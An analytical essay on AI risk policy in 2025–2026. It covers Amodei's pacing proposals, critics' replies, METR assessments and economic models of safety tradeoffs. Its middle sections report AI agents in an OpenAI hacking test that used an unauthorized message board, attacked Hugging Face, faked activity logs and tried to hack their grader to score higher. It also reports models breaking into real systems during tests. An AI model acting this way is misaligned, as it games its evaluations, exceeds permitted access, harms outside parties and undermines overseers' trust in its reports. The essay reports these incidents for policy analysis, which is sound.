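The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated decisions affect people, thinks talk of AGI distorts policy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI has long-term risks. But they object to treating AGI as inevitable, because people who assume it is coming ask only how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should decide.

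Loi and colleagues also distrust calculations like Bostrom's, in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people today, including violations of their rights. The 1 percent comes from asking experts about something that has never happened, so it can't be checked the way the odds of a coin toss can, by tossing many coins. Loi and colleagues think such calculations favor dangers that are easy to model, so other paths to catastrophe get less attention. For example, human rights abuses could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to deal with a danger to everyone.

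Their criticism of the companies is that a distant catastrophe costs them nothing today, and they can keep making profits unless everyone dies, when profits would no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible while it resists rules about discrimination, working conditions or the water its data centres use. AlgorithmWatch wants companies and governments to assess how a system would affect people's rights before they use it, and to give those people a say. When it tested chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that safeguards against false information failed to recognize and protect regional candidates.

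The warning about invented precision is fair, and it applies to the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent. But governments still have to decide without an estimate, and one that does nothing is also acting on a guess. The case for preventing extinction also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths. Not everyone who fears superintelligence considers it inevitable, and the people who signed the October statement wanted governments to forbid it.

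Loi and colleagues say that the two approaches could in theory help each other but conflict as long as one of them always puts extinction first. Money and political attention are limited, so the conflict is partly real. But some rules serve both purposes. An outside auditor with access to a company's records could look for both discrimination and signs that a model had deceived its developers, and an employee who reports either needs the same protection from being fired.

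## 2026: why some AI company heads asked for a slower pace

In 2023 no company answered the call for a pause, and Sam Altman objected to its fixed length. By mid-September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk (whose xAI is now part of SpaceX) and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed that frontier AI should advance more slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained his change of mind most fully, in essays from January, June and September.

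### From disclosure to a power to block models

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned in January about what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. He thought existing models might be only one to two years from building the next generation on their own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies were cautious. According to Lawfare, a legal website, Amodei wanted the search for evidence to be honest enough that it could also show a lack of danger, and he wanted rules to spare small companies far from the frontier.

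In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation until then. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and hoped the information would help lawmakers write stricter and narrower laws later.

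Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic kept from general sale in April because it was so good at hacking, convinced Amodei that stricter laws were needed now. He wrote that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of national strategic importance. Outside tests support part of this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, to a level that the earlier trend would have reached about seven months later, around November. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

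Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed how much damage someone could do with a frontier model, but not that a model would attack anyone against its developer's wishes. It is also a weak argument for slower progress, because defenders used the same ability to repair their software. In June, Amodei asked for tests rather than a slowdown. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a dangerous model's release, but only because of those dangers and with protections against political favoritism.

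This is close to the licence that Altman had described to the Senate in 2023. Amodei wanted to regulate AI models more strictly but many of the products that come from them less strictly. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and he feared that this process would delay the cures AI helps to discover.

### The summer's attacks

On July 8 OpenAI started a set of hacking tests with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that agents also attacked Modal Labs, and that they did all this to score higher on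 the tests.

According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and it noticed only after the attack. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent used the board and no more than 3.5 percent took part in the attack. But companies now run so many agents that a small percentage can be hundreds of attackers.

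The evidence about this incident is unusually good. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts, and they published 91 pages of analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. The incident is strong evidence that current models sometimes pursue a high score in ways nobody asked for, that they can cooperate in doing so, and that a leading company can fail to notice.

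The incident is weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had switched off their safety filters. They may have treated the whole internet as part of the exercise. That innocent explanation does not easily account for the faked activity logs or the agents' attempts to hack the program that graded them.

Incidents at other companies make it hard to blame OpenAI alone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins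 by their models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for each new level of ability. On July 28 employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the request, counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

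The signatories know the technology well, and many of them would lose money if their companies grew more slowly, so their worry deserves to be taken seriously. They asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, though some wanted much more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an uncontrolled burst of AI progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said people had to coordinate to slow the race if they wanted to survive.

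### Why time might be more useful now than in 2023

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and asked for an immediate slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought the attack did little damage only because the agents were not yet very capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

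Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to work on alignment.

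The comparison with bacteria is persuasive about alignment research but leaves out other uses of time. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 hiring experts and deciding who would inspect AI companies. Amodei writes that the public needs more time to decide how to use AI, which was also true three years earlier. He would probably reply with the argument from June, that lawmakers could not have prepared well for dangers when nobody knew what form they would take.

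His reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. At some point the models will be too dangerous to study safely, and a slowdown will come too late. Amodei's evidence that this point is near is his forecast about the internet, which he doesn't support with a calculation. The forecast requires agents to become much more capable while keeping the same faults, but every frontier company now has good reason to correct those faults. It remains plausible if companies close off the message boards and monitor their tests better but can't remove the agents' tendency to chase a score by any means.

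### METR's measurement of the acceleration

Two months later, METR used Anthropic's internal data to test the claim about faster progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

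If that is right, six months now bring as much progress on these tasks as a year did before. Halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to its 2024 and 2025 level, which few people considered slow at the time.

METR's agreement with Amodei carries some weight because METR has criticized Anthropic's own evidence on this subject. In May METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall danger. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. In November METR added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

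The estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company. These tasks have clear instructions and a clear way to check the result, whereas much of research is deciding what to try. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Figures on how much code AI writes would be a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, explains that faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the same work takes 56 percent of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast unless the rest of the work also sped up.

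### Three steps, and the limit that China sets

Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished model.
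2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need help from governments, because some agreements of this kind may be illegal.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other companies. Evaluators make a slowdown possible, though they don't cause one by themselves, because no company will hold back for long if it suspects its rivals are secretly breaking the agreement. In November, Amodei added principles for a law, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

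Amodei argues that democracies can slow down without China only by the size of their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese developers would neglect alignment and that, even if their AI stayed under control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the lead at six to nine months.

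The American lead looks too short to gain the year or two that Amodei wants. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace, while China keeps its own. China catches up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress instead of 18, so they have gained nine months. Slowing by a different amount would change how soon China catches up, but the time gained would still equal the original lead. Chhabra thinks the lead could be around 18 months if Chinese companies stopped training their models on the answers of American ones. Without that, or an agreement with China, the plan falls short of Amodei's goal by at least three months and perhaps by 18. China might also progress more slowly with fewer new American models to copy, which would give the Americans more time.

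Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks that Amodei treats a Chinese lead as a disaster without saying what that lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers. He also sees a contradiction, since Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei's passage about China covers both possibilities. Bauschard's warning that a large lead could make war more likely is harder to answer. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

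The Toda Peace Institute objects that dangers this large need rules that cover more than a coalition of democracies, and it wants the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next big advance. Amodei's plan also includes global coordination. But democracies can agree on standards among themselves much sooner, and the institute's process would include countries that have little reason to hurry.

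### Sacks: slow down if you want to

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the evening of September 12, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had all publicly said yes to Amodei. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had rejected the idea of a slowdown two days earlier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had been discussing the need for pacing for weeks. A public post commits a company to little, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI slowed its frontier work after the attack.

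President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, who had been the White House adviser on AI until March and still led the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that they are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If they don't want superintelligence, he wrote, they can agree among themselves not to build it. He told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability.

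Sacks had long distrusted Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices, known for long waits, that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that whether regulation helps big companies or restrains them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026).

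Sacks is right that nobody forces these companies to race, and Anthropic later showed that a company can delay a model by itself. But slowing down alone may be expensive. Suppose two rivals would each be worth $1 trillion if both slowed down, and $900 billion if both raced, because racing makes a ruinous accident more likely. If only one slows down, it loses customers and is worth $600 billion, while the other is worth $1.2 trillion. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worth $100 billion less than if both had slowed down.

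An agreement among the companies would solve the problem, and Sacks tells them to make one. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, which is why the companies asked for an exemption. Sacks's fear of a cartel is still reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop could also discuss prices. A government-set limit would avoid both difficulties, but Sacks rejects that too.

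He relies instead on product liability and the market. But the attack on Hugging Face, the most alarming incident of the year, did so little damage that a lawsuit over it would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, even though the same behavior in a stronger model might be catastrophic.

### Karpf: the leader should not set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere and right that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei design the remedy. Karpf writes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

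Whether a slowdown favors the leader depends on its form. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival. If every company has to halve its pace, the rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's current level, so the lead doubles to six months. If regulators instead cap how capable any model may be, and Anthropic has already reached the cap, the rival catches up in three months. Amodei proposes limits on the rate of progress, and he writes that coordinated pacing would spare companies from "sacrificing commercial advantage". That supports Karpf's suspicion, but it doesn't show that limiting the rate would be bad for safety, and a government could choose a cap instead.

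Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there, and the government can impose large fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that if Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators more, the evaluators are no longer independent. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts. Sacks also questioned METR's independence.

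METR's record is better than this suggests, since it publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and corrected the company again in November. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish, and it could end the arrangement. Evaluators seem able to criticize companies but not compel them, which is a good reason to guarantee their access by law, as Amodei also wants. A law could fund evaluators through a fee on all frontier companies and make evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed. These rules would address much of what Karpf says about salaries.

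### Coxon and Bengio: leave the companies

Other critics thought the companies were doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.

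Amodei's plan looks small for a risk that large. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he doesn't say how much slower companies should go. If the risk is 12 percent and pacing removes a third of it, 8 percent remains, which is far more than people accept from any other technology. Supporters can answer that the government had just refused even this much, so a stricter plan had no better chance. A weak plan does harm mainly if it leads lawmakers to believe that the companies are already handling the problem.

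On October 8, Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to resign in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei's own theory of a race to the top gives this some support, because researchers who leave should influence a company just as recruits who turn it down do. If they stay, their work may also help the company sell its models and so speed up the race.

But the people who leave are the most likely to notice a danger. Two employees warned OpenAI about its poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, and the July statement attracted attention because its signatories worked at the companies they wanted to slow down. If Coxon's colleagues resign one at a time, Anthropic can replace each of them with someone less worried. A joint threat to resign is much stronger, as OpenAI's staff showed when they got Altman reinstated in 2023, but nobody has organized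 one on that scale to win a safety measure.

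## 2024 to 2026: economists estimate how much growth to give up for safety

Amodei asked for slower progress without saying how much slower. Between 2023 and 2026, several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom built models that can be used to calculate this kind of tradeoff from numerical assumptions. Their conclusions range from shutting AI down immediately to accepting a very high risk of extinction. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of wealth and long life, and about how well safety research works.

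### How much danger extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in an economics journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Jones imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, then switches it off and keeps the wealth. Jones chose 10 percent to be generous to AI, since American incomes have grown by about 2 percent a year. He called his figures for the danger "completely made up".

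Each extra year of using the AI makes people 10 percent richer but puts their lives at risk. To compare the two, both have to be measured in the same units. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should use the AI.

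As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption. Society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss of life from a 1 percent annual risk then equals the 10 percent gain in consumption from another year of using it. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption from the start, which exceeds the gain, so society should never use the AI.

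How soon the stopping point arrives depends on *γ*, the number that Aschenbrenner also used to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. Call today's consumption 1 and someone's consumption *c*. If *γ* is 1, a person's well-being in a year is 6 + ln *c*, which grows without limit. If *γ* is 2, it is

7 − 1/*c*

Today that equals 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Unlimited wealth would then improve life by just a sixth, which doesn't justify much risk.

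| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones notes that much economic research focuses on values of *γ* of 1 or more, and he finds the results for values of 1 or less unappealing. But economists usually estimate *γ* from ordinary choices, such as how much people save or insure, and nobody has made those choices while becoming 55 times richer.

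The model also implies that poor people should accept more danger than rich ones. If *γ* is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times a year's consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. A 2 percent yearly risk is as bad for that person as losing 5 percent of consumption, so they would want to use an AI that the average American would shut down. A government that regulates AI based on American values also decides for billions of poorer people.

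### Longer lives

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones replaced the yearly danger with a one-time risk that everyone dies when society adopts the AI. He compared total well-being over all future years with and without the AI, giving later years somewhat less weight. The table gives his results for *γ* = 2, along with the totals from his formula.

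| What the AI brings | Total well-being if everyone survives | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because society doesn't adopt it | 325 | |
| 10 percent growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite wealth immediately | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |

The highest acceptable risk in the last row is 29 percent because a 71 percent chance of 458 is worth about as much as a certain 325. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they justify taking much more risk than infinite wealth does.

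Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting. When Jones gave later years more weight, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite wealth fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from counting more people rather than from making anyone's life better. If births stay the same and everyone lives twice as long, the world holds twice as many people. Someone who simply adds up well-being would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve that, though many people would reject that way of counting.

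Jones names two things his model leaves out. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people feel the first is worse. It also doesn't let society wait until AI is safer, though a cure that arrives ten years late at a tenth of the risk may be much better than the same cure today. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was best in some cases.

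Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a wider set of futures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the best, which they call cornucopia, AI runs the whole economy for people's benefit, and output grows about as fast as the supply of computers and robots, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. In the others, an AI with different goals takes control. It might kill everyone immediately, or much later, after learning something new or gaining a new ability. A long period of safety and prosperity would then be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

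Growiec and Prettner expect people to hand over control gradually even if no AI seizes it, because a company that waits for human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. They find that a government acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the danger. If it couldn't remove the danger completely, it might choose not to develop the AI. As in Jones's model, it might instead choose to go ahead if well-being has no upper limit, but it would still pay heavily for safety.

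### What to spend on reducing the risk

Paying for safety is easier than giving up AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of the people at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person.

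In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculated that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

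The 15.8 percent figure looks much too high for the assumptions behind it. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and in the main case spending that much lowers risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The error seems to come from mismatched units. The model treats ten years as one period but measures the value of life in single years of income, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as no greater than one. The averages from the simulations have the same problem.

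Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,600 per American, so it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's chance of death by at least 0.086 percentage points. If the risk of death from AI is 1 percent, the spending would have to eliminate about a twelfth of it, but less than a hundredth if the risk is 10 percent, which is within the range of typical answers in surveys of AI experts. This calculation counts only American lives, although the spending would also protect people in other countries and future generations.

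Gilson (2026) reports that 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones's view that the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well be true, but it depends on how large the risk is and whether anyone can find enough useful projects. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research. The tax would also charge companies for some of the danger they create for others.

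### Learning before it is too late to turn back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued for adopting a dangerous technology slowly if its harm is hard to reverse and people learn about that harm over time. Use would begin on a limited scale and expand as people find out more.

Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of permanent damage if everyone adopts it. In a year, researchers will know whether it is harmful. Waiting costs $100 billion and avoids an expected loss of $200 billion, so waiting is better. If people could repair the damage for $500 billion, the expected loss would be only $50 billion, and they should adopt the technology immediately. A permanent loss of control over AI is an extreme case of damage that nobody can repair.

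This argument is strongest when people learn simply by waiting. But some dangers become visible only when people use a technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research by the economist Joshua Gans, which finds that this kind of learning generally favors faster adoption. The people who learned most about AI agents in 2026 did so because companies had built and tested them in large numbers.

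In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied both kinds of learning together. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful, and it can't undo any expansion. The company wants to expand more than is best for society, because it keeps too much of the gain or suffers too little of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator.

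They propose a speed limit that changes with the evidence. At each date, the regulator works out, using only what it knows, how far it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself. That becomes the limit, and the company may go slower without penalty. For example, the regulator might allow a training run twice as large as the last one after reassuring tests, but no increase after a test in which a model deceived its developers.

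Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule or tax gives society a better result in the worst case. If the company expands as fast as the limit allows, society does as well as it would have with the regulator in charge. If the company goes slower, it may have learned something worrying, or it may want more evidence before an expansion it can't undo. Because the company is more eager to expand than society is, society is at least as well off when it holds back as it would be if the company went up to the limit, and so benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to see it. With a tax, the regulator has to guess how eager the company is. A tax that is too low won't stop a very eager company, and one that is too high may stop a useful technology.

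The paper also proves that the adjustable limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace later. This matters because a company has good reason to test a regulator it expects to back down.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information, and a regulator that knows very little might set a bad limit. The best rule for the worst case may also be too strict on average, for instance if the company is well informed and almost as careful as society would like. The model has one company and no foreign rival, so it supports adjusting the pace of AI to the evidence but can't show whether a single country should do so.

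### Bostrom's case for accepting more risk

In 2003, Bostrom concluded that anyone who counts future generations should put safety far ahead of speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths.

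Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly chance of death would be so low that they would live about 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. People gain expected years of life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The figure only compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't a recommendation to accept such a risk. It also depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If people counted each later year for 3 percent less than the one before, it would be about 44 percent even with the full 1,400 years.

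The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before it arrives. Suppose the risk of dying in the launch starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The table shows a person's chance of living to see superintelligence and surviving its launch. One column uses a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which Bostrom's 40 years imply if the rate stays constant. The other uses 0.7 percent, roughly the share of the world's population that now dies each year.

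| Delay | Risk at launch | Chance of benefiting, 2.5% die each year | Chance of benefiting, 0.7% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 year | 16% | 82% | 83% |
| 3 years | 10% | 83% | 88% |
| 5 years | 7% | 82% | 90% |
| 8 years | 3% | 79% | 91% |
| 10 years | 2% | 76% | 91% |

The best delay is about three years at the higher death rate, a constant 2.5 percent, and about eight years at the lower one. The lower rate is more accurate for the next decade because most people alive today are far from old age. The higher rate overstates how many of them would die while waiting, so it makes an early launch look better than it is. An 80-year-old would still have good reason to want a shorter delay than a 20-year-old.

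Bostrom finds that the best delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon disappears, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when research is fairly slow but still useful. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years.

He also considers pausing at different stages and finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers may learn much more from the system they are about to release than from a weaker one. Suppose that studying the finished system lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in the first month, 1 in the second, half a point in the third, and so on. At the higher death rate, waiting a month is as bad as adding about 0.2 points of risk, so the pause should last four months, compared with six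 at the lower death rate.

A late pause is also the hardest to carry out safely. The finished system might escape while researchers study it, or a rival might steal it. The company would give up the most money just when its lead seemed most valuable. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead* called arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, and included Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* among them. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader objected that it assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it to support going faster. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the paper's approach as the correct moral view, but that it could be part of a more complicated one. The paper weakens the claim that only reckless people would accept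 a 5 or 10 percent risk, but it doesn't show that developers may impose such a risk on people who would refuse it. It also leaves out future generations, which Bostrom once considered the main reason for caution.

### What rivals change

In most of these models a single planner chooses the pace, but real companies have competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, considers both companies racing each other and a planner choosing for all of them, Gan explains. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team could be ahead because it was more capable to begin with.

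A simple example shows why companies may choose differently from a planner. Two equal companies each spend 90 percent of their resources on safety and 10 percent on speed. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 90 percent chance of staying under control, so each company has a 45 percent chance of winning safely. If one company moves to 80 percent safety and 20 percent speed, it becomes twice as fast as its rival and its chance of winning rises to two thirds. Its AI would then have only an 80 percent chance of staying under control, but its chance of winning safely still rises to 53 percent.

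The rival then has a reason to cut safety too. Both companies keep cutting until each spends two thirds of its resources on safety, when neither can gain by changing alone. By then the chance of catastrophe has risen from 10 to 33 percent, and each company's chance of winning safely has fallen from 45 to 33 percent. Adding a third company would raise the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. A law that kept both original companies spending 90 percent of their resources on safety would make everyone better off, including the companies.

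### Four ways to slow a company down

To turn an ideal pace into a law, a government has to choose something it can limit. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four options for American companies:

1. Pause work on stronger models and use all compute to serve customers. This is simple to start, but companies could still prepare data for later training and find ways to run their models more efficiently.
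2. Require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable.
3. Allow companies to use only models that are at least nine months old when they automate AI research. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the time when a model could secretly influence the training of its successor.
4. Limit the danger directly, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

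The second option requires distinguishing safety research from other research, which is often impossible. The AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that disguised its best capability research as safety research would then have to share it with competitors. But this rule might discourage companies from using their most advanced methods in safety research, where those methods would be most useful. The group suggests starting at 5 percent and raising the requirement once the rules work.

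A fixed share of compute also slows progress most at the beginning, although the danger is greatest near the end. A limit on danger would let a company move quickly while that was safe, and would reward it for using a safer but less efficient design. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if assessors are competent and independent. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and bias in their estimate would be hard to prove.

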